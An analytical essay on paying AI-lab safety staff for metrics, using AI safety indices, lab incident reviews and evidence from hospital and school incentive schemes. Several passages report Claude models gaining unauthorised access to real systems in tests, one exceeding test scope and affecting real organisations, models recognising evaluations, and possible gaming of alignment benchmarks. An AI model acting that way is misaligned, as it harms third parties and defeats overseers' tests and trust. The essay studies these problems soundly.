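An outside score at least partly stops a team from grading its own work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies twice a year, and its summer 2026 index covers nine of them on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts read a file of evidence and give letter grades, which the institute averages. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0), ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), which both got a C. The institute wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies, and a board could add financial pressure by tying executive pay to it. But a company can meet two of the ten information-sharing indicators without changing a model, by answering the institute's survey and by endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree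 it is safe. The experts choose their own weights, so nobody outside the panel can tell how much either step would raise a grade.

### Four questions to ask first

A lab can screen any of these numbers, or one it has invented itself, by asking:

1. Does the metric cover most of the job's value?
2. Can the person it rewards influence the measurement?
3. Does it still track safety when people aim at it?
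4. Is it steady enough to separate good work from luck?

A number that fails one of these can still be worth watching. The trouble starts when someone's bonus depends on it.

Coverage is a practical substitute for calculating congruity, which was only 0.2 for the jailbreak rate in Ruth's example. Few labs could calculate congruity for a real job, but they could take the ten findings that most changed their decisions about models last year and count how many moved the metric. The count might be eight for someone who maintains filters all day and zero for an exploratory researcher. The *AI Safety Index* covers more than the other six metrics, but it grades whole companies, so at most it could suit an executive's contract. The Future of Life Institute also warns that the index's reliance on observable practices may undervalue things such as safety culture.

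### Who controls the measurement

Incident counts depend heavily on how thoroughly a lab searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed three such cases in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

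Anyone with a bonus for a low count would have had a reason to stop at three. Such a bonus also discourages staff from reporting what they see. Some failures escape even people who are looking in good faith. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, says Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. A count of known failures would have missed the gap during those months.

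Outside review helps, although a lab can still control what reviewers see and publish. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had far more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

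Those terms may be acceptable for informing the public, but they are a weaker basis for an executive's bonus if that executive has a say in the redactions. The remedy is simpler for a researcher like Ruth, because someone outside her team can choose the prompts, run the test and check the grader. She should not see the prompts beforehand.

### Whether the metric still tracks safety

Some safety scores rise even when the safety team does nothing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of language models a general capability score, based on what their results on ordinary benchmarks had in common, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks followed it closely. A safety team whose bonus depends on such a benchmark gets paid whenever the company trains a stronger model.

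Researchers have since built tests meant to separate safety from capability. For *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first asked models what they believed about a fact and then pressed them to misstate it, so that ignorance would not count as lying. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A lab that has only an older benchmark could plot models' safety scores against their capability and reward a team for how far its model scores above the trend line, though it would need results from many comparable models to draw that line.

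Newer tests also become less useful over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that benchmarks are saturating, meaning that leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them, and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. A more serious problem is that developers may train models towards the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Bonuses tied to those benchmarks would give staff a financial reason not to investigate whether models are gaming them.

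A related problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. For a random pair, one from a test and one from real use, the best model they tried, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

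More recent figures come from Anthropic's behaviour audits. Anthropic examines the transcripts with tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge scores how far awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed awareness tied to a concrete choice, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This doesn't mean the model behaved better in 43% of audits than it would in real use. As cheema complains, Anthropic has published almost nothing on how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

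An invented example shows how this could affect a bonus. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 30% of the audits, the measured rate is 7.3%. If a later version recognises 60%, the rate falls to 4.6%, although the model behaves just as badly in use. At Ruth's rate of $10,000 per percentage point, that drop would earn someone $27,000. This could happen without anyone intending it, because training against bad audit results could teach a model to spot audits.

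Experts can also disagree about why a model's behaviour improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test in nine of 43 runs at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. A manager deciding who had earned a bonus for the improvement would be no better able to tell which explanation was right.

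Even a correct verdict of "low risk" may be weak evidence about the quality of the safety team's work. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess matched Anthropic's view that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely as of July 2026, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that catastrophic risk from AI speeding up AI research was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

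Paying for a low risk rating would therefore reward safety staff for the models' limits and punish them when their colleagues remove those limits. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low" between its two reports. The safety team could have done its best work in that period and still lost such a bonus.

### Telling good work from luck

Serious incidents are rare, so a team's incident count is poor evidence of how good the team is. If incidents occur independently at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is e^(−average). A weak team that averages two incidents a year would then have about a 14% chance of a year with none, compared with about 37% for a better team that averages one.

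| Incidents in a year | Team averaging two | Team averaging one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 37% |
| One | 27% | 37% |
| Two or more | 59% | 26% |

If a lab paid a bonus for an incident-free year, the weak team would earn it in 14% of years and the better team would miss it in 63%. Paying whichever team had fewer incidents isn't much better. Even though the better team is twice as good, it would win in only 61% of years. The weak team would win in 18%, and the two would tie in 21%.

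Waiting longer helps only slowly. Over five years the better team would come out ahead 88% of the time, but by then the lab would have replaced its models many times, and probably much of both teams. Real incidents also arrive in clusters. All four of the cybersecurity incidents in Anthropic's assessment happened in tests from the same outside partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration. When one mistake can cause several incidents, the count is even weaker evidence about the team than the Poisson figures suggest. Software companies avoid much of this problem by tracking frequent events, such as failed requests, but a safety team has no comparably frequent events to track for the failures it fears most.

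The jailbreak rate is steadier, though still less steady than it looks. If the true rate is 2% and the lab draws 400 fresh prompts for each test, chance alone would produce a result of 1.25% or lower about 19% of the time and 3% or higher about 11% of the time. If Ruth's bonus depended on the fall from one test to the next, she would earn $10,000 or more in nearly one comparison in five without having changed the filter.

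Using the same 400 prompts each time would remove most of that luck, but it would also make it much easier to train the filter on them. A larger fresh sample would reduce the luck without this risk. Even with 4,000 prompts, though, Ruth would typically gain or lose about $3,000 by chance, which is a reason to lower the bonus rate as well as enlarge the test.

An executive whose bonus depends on a letter grade could lose all of it over a small difference in score. OpenAI scored 2.28 on the *AI Safety Index*, 0.02 short of the C+ it had received in the previous edition. The overall score is the average of six areas, so moving up one step in any of them, such as from B− to B, would have added 0.05 and kept the C+. If a board insists on using the index, it should base pay on the numerical score, preferably averaged over several editions.

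### Paying for accuracy when an AI does most of the work

A lab could measure Ruth's accuracy in safety work by having experts check a sample of her verdicts. Rewarding her for that accuracy is a problem, because an AI has often reached the verdict before she does. This is likely to become more common. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, probably mainly because AI now does much of the research.

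Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse what happens to pay in such a job. An AI assistant gives a wrong answer with probability p. A person checks it with effort e, between 0 and 1, and catches an error with probability q(e). The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the person misses it, so

accuracy = 1 − p·(1 − q(e))

In a simple case, q(e) = e and effort costs the person ½e². If the employer pays R for each correct answer, an extra unit of effort raises expected pay by R·p, because effort matters only when the AI has made a mistake. The person therefore chooses e = R·p. To keep effort at 0.5, the employer has to pay R = 0.5/p.

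| AI's error rate | Reward per correct answer | Average pay per task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| 2% | 25.00 | 24.75 |
| 0.2% | 250.00 | 249.75 |

The effort costs the person 0.125 in every row, but the pay rises about a hundredfold because most of it rewards answers the AI would have got right anyway.

Bastani and Cachon described this problem in 2025 for simple payment schemes. Yin and colleagues prove that it affects any scheme in which pay depends only on accuracy and rises with it, including random spot checks, bonuses for reaching a target and comparisons with other workers' answers. Some schemes may slow the increase, but the cost still grows without limit as p approaches zero. They assume that pay can't be negative. In theory, an employer could avoid this result by fining people heavily for each mistake, but it would struggle to hire anyone.

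Ruth's grader shows how weak the incentive to check its verdicts can get. It marked 400 answers and wrongly passed at least seven, or 1.75%. Suppose those seven were the only mistakes and the lab paid Ruth $10 for each correct verdict. She would earn $3,930 by accepting all its verdicts and $4,000 by correcting the seven mistakes, so the 13 hours she spent on the odd transcripts would have earned her an extra $70.

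Yin and colleagues propose planting tasks on which the employer has deliberately made the AI's answer wrong, and paying a bonus for each one the person corrects. The planted tasks look like the rest, so the person has to work on every task. If a fraction ρ of the tasks are planted and the bonus is B, the person chooses effort e = ρ·B in the simple case, which doesn't depend on p. With 5% planted tasks and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5 and the average cost per task is 0.25, however good the AI becomes.

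Ruth's lab could do this by adding 20 transcripts that it knows contain forbidden answers, labelling them as refusals and paying her $200 for each one she catches. She would earn nothing if she skipped the work and $4,000 if she caught all 20. Someone would have to remove the planted transcripts before calculating the jailbreak rate, or the risk report would include failures that never happened.

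The model assumes that people check answers only for money, so it probably exaggerates how little Ruth would do without a bonus. It also assumes that she can't pick out the planted cases, which may be hard to arrange because her job is to notice oddities. And the lab can plant only the kinds of failure it already knows about, so before that Wednesday nobody at Ruth's lab could have planted a transcript like the seven she found.

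## Evidence from hospitals on whether unpaid tasks suffer

For more than twenty years, governments and insurers have paid doctors and hospitals for measured results, and medical records show what happened to some of the care that these payments didn't reward. Health care is therefore one of the few fields where researchers can study on a large scale whether rewarding some tasks draws effort away from others. These schemes can fail in two ways. The rewarded care may improve only in the records, or it may improve because doctors and hospitals neglect other care.

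### Family doctors in Britain

In April 2004 Britain's National Health Service began paying family doctors for their scores on about 150 measures, in a scheme called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. A practice earned points for the share of its patients who got a particular check or treatment, such as a blood pressure reading for people with diabetes. The scheme determined up to a quarter of a practice's income, and by 2007 a full score was worth about £31,000 per doctor.

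*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) examined what happened to unpaid care, using the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. It projected the trend for each of 23 paid and 19 unpaid tasks from the three years to March 2003, then compared the projections with what doctors actually did.

| Gap between actual care and the earlier trend, in percentage points | First year | Third year |
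|---|---|---|
| Paid tests and record-keeping | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Paid prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid tests and record-keeping | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unpaid prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

In the first year, the gaps between unpaid care and its trend were small enough to be due to chance. By the third year, it was clearly below trend, which looks like displacement that took time to develop.

Unpaid care did not get worse in absolute terms, though. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood sugar test on record rose from 25% in 2000–01 to 78% in 2006–07, which counts as a shortfall only because the old trend would have taken it to 91%. Whether doctors neglected these patients therefore depends on whether such a steep rise would have continued without the scheme. Nobody can check this, because every practice in the country joined at the same time. Doran and colleagues found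 that the first two years of data predicted the third quite well, but the result in the table relies on a prediction four years ahead, not one.

If the old trends would have flattened anyway, the table makes both paid and unpaid care look worse than they were. The difference between the two is less sensitive to this problem. For tests and record-keeping, it was 9.5 points in the third year, although some of that may reflect gains in paid care rather than losses in unpaid care. I read the study as fairly good evidence of mild displacement, but poor evidence of its size.

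*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. It doesn't settle whether unpaid care suffered either, because its figures for unpaid care come from Doran and colleagues' study. The review has much more evidence on paid care. After one year, the typical indicator among the 83 measured was 6.1 points above its earlier trend. After three years, the typical gain was only 0.7 points across the 72 indicators that could still be compared. Some of this decline is a ceiling effect, since a practice that already tests 95% of its patients has little room to improve.

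Some of the first-year gain also came from better record-keeping. Performance on four of the paid tasks in Doran and colleagues' study was more than 30 points above trend, and all four tasks consisted of recording whether a patient smoked. Doctors may already have been asking about smoking without recording the answers. Ho and colleagues describe a probable case of gaming. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings taken at other times of year, and were right at the target.

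Evidence on patients' health is mixed. Emergency admissions that good care for the paid conditions might have prevented fell by 2.7% in the first year and 7.7% by the third, compared with unrelated admissions. Other health policies targeted the same admissions, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the scheme. Deaths from the conditions it covered fell no faster than in similar countries. One reason may be that the scheme didn't pay more for care that was expected to do more good. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* (2012) finds no relationship between the payments for 28 indicators and published estimates of the lives and healthy years that each kind of care could save.

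Ho and colleagues also found spillover. Some practices recorded more risk factors and gave more advice on quitting smoking even with patients for whom they earned nothing. But patients reported seeing the same doctor slightly less often, and staff in several interview studies said they paid less attention to the patient's reason for coming in, which no indicator covered.

### When the payments stopped

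The UK health service stopped paying for many quality indicators in 2014. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 of these indicators with six that kept their payment, using records from 2010 to 2017. Scores on all 12 fell immediately and were still down after three years. The Jersey Evening Post reports that the declines in clinical checks ranged from 9.2% for thyroid tests to 37.5% for blood sugar tests in people with serious mental illness. Four of the six still-paid indicators hardly changed.

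Doctors may still give advice when they are no longer paid for recording it, so part of the drop was probably a change in record-keeping again. The fall in laboratory testing is harder to explain that way, and Minchin and colleagues concluded from it that patients' care had changed.

Scotland ended the whole scheme in 2016 while England kept it, which gave researchers the comparison country they had lacked in 2004. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) found in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* that Scottish scores were lower than expected on 12 of 16 indicators after one year and on 10 after three. Scores for the two most demanding checks fell by more than 20 points, but treatment scores were no different from England's by the third year.

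Ho and colleagues compared the effects of introducing and removing payment for 14 groups of indicators. Three years after each change, the typical gain from introducing payment was 1.4 points, and the typical loss from removing it was 3.9. Motivation crowding-out may be part of the reason, but the difference could also come from measuring each effect against a projection of the earlier trend. Scores were already rising when payment began, so the projection could have understated the gain, but they were flat when payment ended, so it would not have understated the loss in the same way.

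Scores can fall even when practices keep the money. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, local health officials let practices swap the national scheme for a broader local one without losing income, and 29 of 36 accepted. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) found a small but statistically significant reduction in performance on the national measures. The local officials should have expected this, since they had asked doctors to spend their time on something else, and it would be a poor reason to call the local scheme a failure.

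### Medical groups in California

An American scheme with much smaller bonuses had a control group from the start. In 2002 the insurer PacifiCare offered medical groups in California a bonus for each of five clinical targets they met. An average group could earn at most about $30,000 a year. In 2003 a coalition of six insurers, including PacifiCare, adopted nearly the same measures, which made the possible bonuses about ten times as large. The controls were medical groups in Washington and Oregon, for which PacifiCare published the same scores but paid no bonuses.

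*Can you get what you pay for?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2010) used those north-western groups as its comparison. PacifiCare's small bonus had no detectable effect on the targets that groups had a realistic chance of meeting. The larger bonus raised cervical cancer screening by 3.5 points in its first year and 6.0 in its second, but had no clear effect on breast cancer screening.

Groups earned nothing for screening young women for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, until 2004. It was the unpaid task most likely to benefit from spillover, because a reminder system that brings women in for another kind of screening could easily bring them in for chlamydia screening too, and groups that did well on one tended to do well on both. But chlamydia screening fell by 2.5 points under the small bonus and by 5.3 points in the first year of the large one. After the coalition began paying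 for it too, the shortfall shrank to 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

In terms of Ruth's model, k looked negative but turned out to be positive. Mullen and colleagues suggest that adding another group of patients to an existing reminder system still costs a little, and nobody was paying for that. For the same reason, Ruth's test software might not speed up her transcript reading if nobody rewards her for adapting it.

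Paid tasks could suffer too. Use of the recommended antibiotic fell by about 3 points, although PacifiCare paid a bonus for it. Only PacifiCare did so, and its bonus was roughly a tenth of the coalition's bonuses for other tasks. This is weaker evidence. So is a fall in the unpaid measure of whether patients needed antibiotics at all, which had only five observations from the comparison groups. Two unpaid measures of heart treatment didn't change. Across all 14 measures, Mullen and colleagues found neither a major improvement in care nor a notable disruption.

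Rosenthal, Frank and Li (2005) found that groups already at or above the target when PacifiCare's scheme began improved the least and collected the largest share of the bonuses.

### Penalties for readmissions in American hospitals

The most disputed case is the fine that Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, imposes on hospitals whose patients come back too often. The Affordable Care Act required it in March 2010. Medicare counts the patients who return within 30 days of a stay for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia, and compares that count with the number it would expect given their age, sex and other illnesses. The fines began in October 2012 and could reach 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments at first, and 3% from 2015.

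The formula, which Gupta (2020) sets out in an appendix to *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, is

penalty rate = the sum, over the conditions, of max(0, r − 1) × b / B

Here r is the ratio of actual to expected readmissions for a condition, b is what Medicare pays the hospital for that condition, and B is what it pays the hospital in total. Suppose a hospital gets $100 million from Medicare, including $5 million for heart failure. If its heart failure patients return 10% more often than expected and its other patients don't, it loses 0.1 × 5/100, or 0.5%, of its Medicare payments, which is $500,000. Hospitals earn nothing extra for having fewer readmissions than expected.

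Readmissions fell, for example from 18.9% in 2006 to 16.0% in 2014 among heart attack patients. It is hard to tell how much of the fall the penalty caused, and whether it was good for patients.

#### Whether the fall was real

Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, attributed about half of the apparent improvement to a change in the format of Medicare claims. Until the end of 2010, a claim had room for nine or ten diagnoses. A new electronic format then allowed 25. In November 2010, 81% of hospital stays listed nine or ten diagnoses, and two months later 70% listed eleven or more. The longer lists made patients look sicker than before, though they weren't. That raised the number of readmissions Medicare expected, so the adjusted rate fell even if just as many patients came back.

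Ody and colleagues recalculated the rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. When they counted every diagnosis, readmissions fell 1.04 points a year faster after the law passed than before. With only nine, the difference was 0.54 points, or 48% less. They don't call this gaming, because the claim format changed for unrelated reasons.

They also could not tie the rest of the fall to the penalty, because readmissions fell by about the same proportion for other illnesses at the same hospitals, and at small rural hospitals that were exempt. Either the penalty had no effect, or it led hospitals to improve care for everybody, by about half as much as earlier studies had claimed.

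Gupta reached a more favourable answer by comparing hospitals that expected large penalties with those that expected small ones. In the published version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021), hospitals' response to the penalty explains two-thirds of the fall in readmissions and also a fall in deaths from heart attacks. About half of the effect came from better treatment.

Much of the other half came from hospitals' decisions about whom to admit. According to Gupta's working paper, hospitals became much less likely to admit a returning patient who could trigger a penalty, but no less likely to admit one who couldn't. Medical reasons are unlikely to explain that difference. Gupta also found suggestive evidence that the patients who could trigger a penalty were harmed.

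#### Whether more patients died

A hospital can avoid a readmission by keeping a patient well or by sending the patient home from the emergency department. Deaths should help show which happened more often. In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) divided 8.3 million hospital stays into four 30-month periods, two before the law and two after, and counted deaths within 30 days of discharge.

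The death rate for heart failure rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two early periods, by another 0.49 after the law passed, and by another 0.52 once the fines began. For pneumonia, the rises were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. Heart attack deaths fell after the law passed, in line with Gupta's result. The extra deaths were mainly among patients who had not gone back into hospital, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed. Changyu Shen, a statistician on the team, said that the policy, if it was the cause, may have led to 10,000 additional deaths in five years.

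The fines may not have caused the increase in deaths after discharge. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase linked to the start of the fines when they counted all deaths within 45 days of admission, including those in hospital. Hospitals might have been discharging very ill patients sooner, so that some deaths happened elsewhere. The team still found the increase in deaths after discharge when it excluded hospice patients, but it couldn't rule out that patients were sicker in ways the claims didn't record.

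Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, studied nearly the same patients and found no link between the program and deaths. They checked whether the trend in monthly death rates changed when the law passed or when the fines began. Death rates after heart failure had been rising since 2007, three years before the law, and the trend didn't clearly change at either date.

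A rise that began in 2007 would explain some of the disagreement. It started late in Wadhera and colleagues' first period, so their baseline includes some flat months and is a little too low. By my arithmetic, at the pace Khera and colleagues report, this accounts for only about 0.05 of the 0.22 points by which the heart failure increase exceeded its baseline after the law passed. Khera and colleagues' best estimate is that the heart failure climb also became slightly steeper after the law passed. That change could have been chance, but their margin of error also includes an effect nearly as large as the one Wadhera and colleagues found. For pneumonia, however, the two studies conflict.

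| Study | What it compares | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Ody and colleagues | Penalised conditions and hospitals with exempt ones | Exempt patients may have gained from the penalty too |
| Gupta | Hospitals expecting large and small penalties | Any effect that was the same at every hospital |
| Wadhera and colleagues | Average death rates in four long periods | Anything else that changed nationally around 2010 |
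| Khera and colleagues | The slope of monthly death rates around two dates | An effect too small or gradual to bend the line |

Gupta's approach probably accounts for the new claims form best, because the form reached both hospitals with large penalties and those with small ones. For the same reason, it can't detect harm that occurred at all hospitals. *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* (2021) concludes that the methods of most earlier studies often lack internal validity, meaning they can't reliably separate the penalty's effect from other causes.

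I think some of the improvement was real, but the official figures badly overstated it, and hospitals kept out some patients they should have admitted. Whether this led to deaths is still an open question. Wadhera and colleagues point out that a hospital could have up to 10 to 15 times as much money at stake on readmissions as on keeping patients alive.

### Waiting times in England

Targets can distort behaviour even without a bonus. In the early 2000s the English government gave each hospital a public rating of zero to three stars, based largely on waiting times, and managers of failing hospitals could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

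Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Some left patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when they entered the building. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and some recorded suspiciously many arrivals just under the limit. In the worst case, an eye hospital met its target for new patients by delaying and cancelling follow-up appointments, which had no target, and an estimated 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

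Yet waits did get shorter. Bevan and Hood cite official figures in which the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in 2004. Some of that fall was due to the ambulance trick. Planned operations allow a better test, because Scotland had the same kind of health service without the same pressure to meet targets. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), by Carol Propper and colleagues, compared the two countries and found that the English targets cut waiting times. It found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored work or discharged patients in worse health.

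The two accounts are compatible because Propper and colleagues measured averages across many hospitals, which 25 people at one eye hospital would hardly affect. But a good average offers little reassurance to a safety team worried about a single rare disaster.

### What surgeons did with their own results

Around 1990, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. The reports adjusted for how ill patients were, but surgeons can see risks that the adjustment misses, and turning away the riskiest patients is easier than operating better.

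In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues compared Medicare patients in the two states with patients elsewhere. They found that doctors and hospitals did select against sicker patients. The reports also helped match difficult cases with better hospitals, but on balance costs rose and patients did worse, especially the sickest. The researchers cautioned that this was a short-run result.

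The same thing could happen at an AI lab that published each researcher's record. The obvious way for researchers to protect a good record would be to choose easy projects and leave the hard ones to others.

Publishing results, however, informs surgeons as well as patients about how good each surgeon is. Jonathan Kolstad separated the two effects in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013), using Pennsylvania's reports. If surgeons cared only about income, a report should change their work only to the extent that it could lose or gain them patients. Kolstad estimated that effect from how patients chose surgeons, then compared it with how surgeons responded to news about their own performance that had no bearing on demand. Surgeons responded four times as strongly to this news as to the financial incentive.

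This suggests trying something cheaper than a bonus first. A lab could privately show Ruth how often her verdicts held up on recheck and how her record compares with her colleagues'. She would get the kind of information that led Pennsylvania's surgeons to improve, without the publicity that gives people a reason to avoid hard cases. Kolstad didn't test private reports, though, and heart surgeons may be unusually proud of their work.

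### From hospitals to AI labs

A lab releases only a handful of models a year, which gives it too few events to learn about its own scheme the way these researchers did. About 8.5% of Medicare's heart failure patients died within a month of going home. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher needs about 250,000 patients before the change and as many after it to distinguish a rise of 0.22 percentage points in that rate from chance. The hospital studies had millions of patients, and their results still conflict.

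AI safety work also lacks an agreed final outcome. Even when a hospital scheme measures quality badly, someone can later count deaths or ask surviving patients about their health. *Paying for Health Gains Using Patient Reported Outcome Measures* (Siciliani, Gaughan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best bonus for a hip or knee replacement, which is possible because patients report their own health and economists can put a value on the improvement. Nobody can report an accident that a safeguard prevented, so Ruth and her colleagues might still be arguing about the seven transcripts long after the model had been retired.

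The schemes also paid organisations, not individual employees. A British practice or an American hospital could respond to a bonus by hiring a nurse to do the extra checks. Ruth has only her own 40 hours, so a personal bonus might displace more of her other work than these studies suggest. A bonus for her whole team, with money to hire, would be closer to the hospital schemes.

Some findings should still apply to AI labs, since they concern how people respond to a measured target. In Britain, care that earned no bonus seemed unaffected after one year but was below its trend after three. A lab that reviewed a new bonus after twelve months could easily conclude that the bonus hadn't displaced other work. Waiting three years isn't practical when the models and the metric change every few months, so the lab would do better to have experts read samples of the unmeasured work from the beginning.

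Labs often replace the software that grades their tests, which can distort results much as the change to the American claims form did. If a new grader happens to mark fewer answers as harmful, the jailbreak rate falls and everyone on the team earns a bonus. Ody and colleagues found the problem in the hospital data by recalculating the new data under the old limit of nine diagnoses. A lab can make a similar check by running the old grader alongside the new one for a few months and paying only for improvements that appear in both.

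## Evidence from schools on how the scoring rule changes behaviour

Evidence from schools can help a lab that has decided to pay for a metric and now has to write the formula, because it lets the lab compare different formulas. The hospital studies are of limited use for this, since few of the researchers could make that comparison. Governments and charities have judged teachers by pass marks, group prizes, rankings, and mixtures of test scores and lesson observation, and they ran several of these schemes as randomised trials.

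Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

### Pass marks

Under a pass-mark rule, a school's result is the share of its pupils who reach a set score. Suppose the mark is 50 and three pupils are on track to score 20, 47 and 80. A teacher with time to add five points to one pupil's score can improve the school's result only by helping the pupil on track for 47.

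Chicago's public schools came under two rules of this kind. From 1996 the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading. In 2002 the federal No Child Left Behind Act began to judge schools by the share of pupils who were "proficient". In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach compared pupils tested after each change with pupils who had similar earlier scores but were tested before it. Pupils in the middle of the range improved in reading and maths after both reforms, but the weakest pupils did not. The standard varied between grades and years, and the gains suggested that teachers shifted attention to whichever pupils were near it. Neal and Schanzenbach inferred this from scores, without observing lessons, but it is hard to think of another reason for the gains to follow the pass mark.

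Supporters of such laws wanted to bring business practices into schools, but private firms rarely tie performance pay to objective measures, according to a VoxEU column on the Chicago findings.

A bonus for getting the jailbreak rate below 1% would have the same flaw. On a test of 400 prompts, Ruth could let at most three through. If five get through, she needs to fix only the two easiest, and the bonus gives her no reason to fix the other three, even if they are the most dangerous. If 40 get through, she might not try at all. Paying for each percentage point of improvement would avoid this, but it would still treat every successful prompt as equally bad.

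### High stakes on one test

Some Chicago teachers raised their pupils' scores by changing the answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt estimated how many teachers did this, using every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on the city's multiple-choice tests between 1993 and 2000.

They looked for two signs. The first was a jump in scores that vanished a year later, since pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. For each class they calculated

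fluctuation = g² + (1 − h)²

where g is the class's rank for improvement this year, from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest), and h is the rank for the same pupils' improvement the next year. A class in the middle both times scores 0.5. A class that goes from 0.95 to 0.10 scores 1.71, close to the maximum of 2.

The second sign of cheating was an unusual pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to correct the answers to the same block of questions on many pupils' sheets, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to arise by chance. They also checked whether pupils' answers were too alike overall, whether the similarities were concentrated in certain questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right but easy ones wrong.

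An honest class can have suspicious answers or large score fluctuations, and in most classes the two were only weakly related. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, large fluctuations suddenly became much more common. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating and concluded that cheating happened in at least 4–5% of classes each year. In their 2002 working paper, they estimated that this was about 200 classrooms a year.

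The true figure is probably higher, because Jacob and Levitt's method misses many cases of cheating. When they tested it by correcting six answers for half the students in a class, it caught fewer than 60% of cases. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated classes in which good teaching had raised scores by the same amount.

In 2002 the city let them check their suspicions by retesting more than 100 classes under supervision a few weeks after the original test. The table gives the average improvement since the previous year, in the test's own units. The first three rows are for reading, and the last combines reading and maths.

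| Classes | On the original test | On the supervised retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
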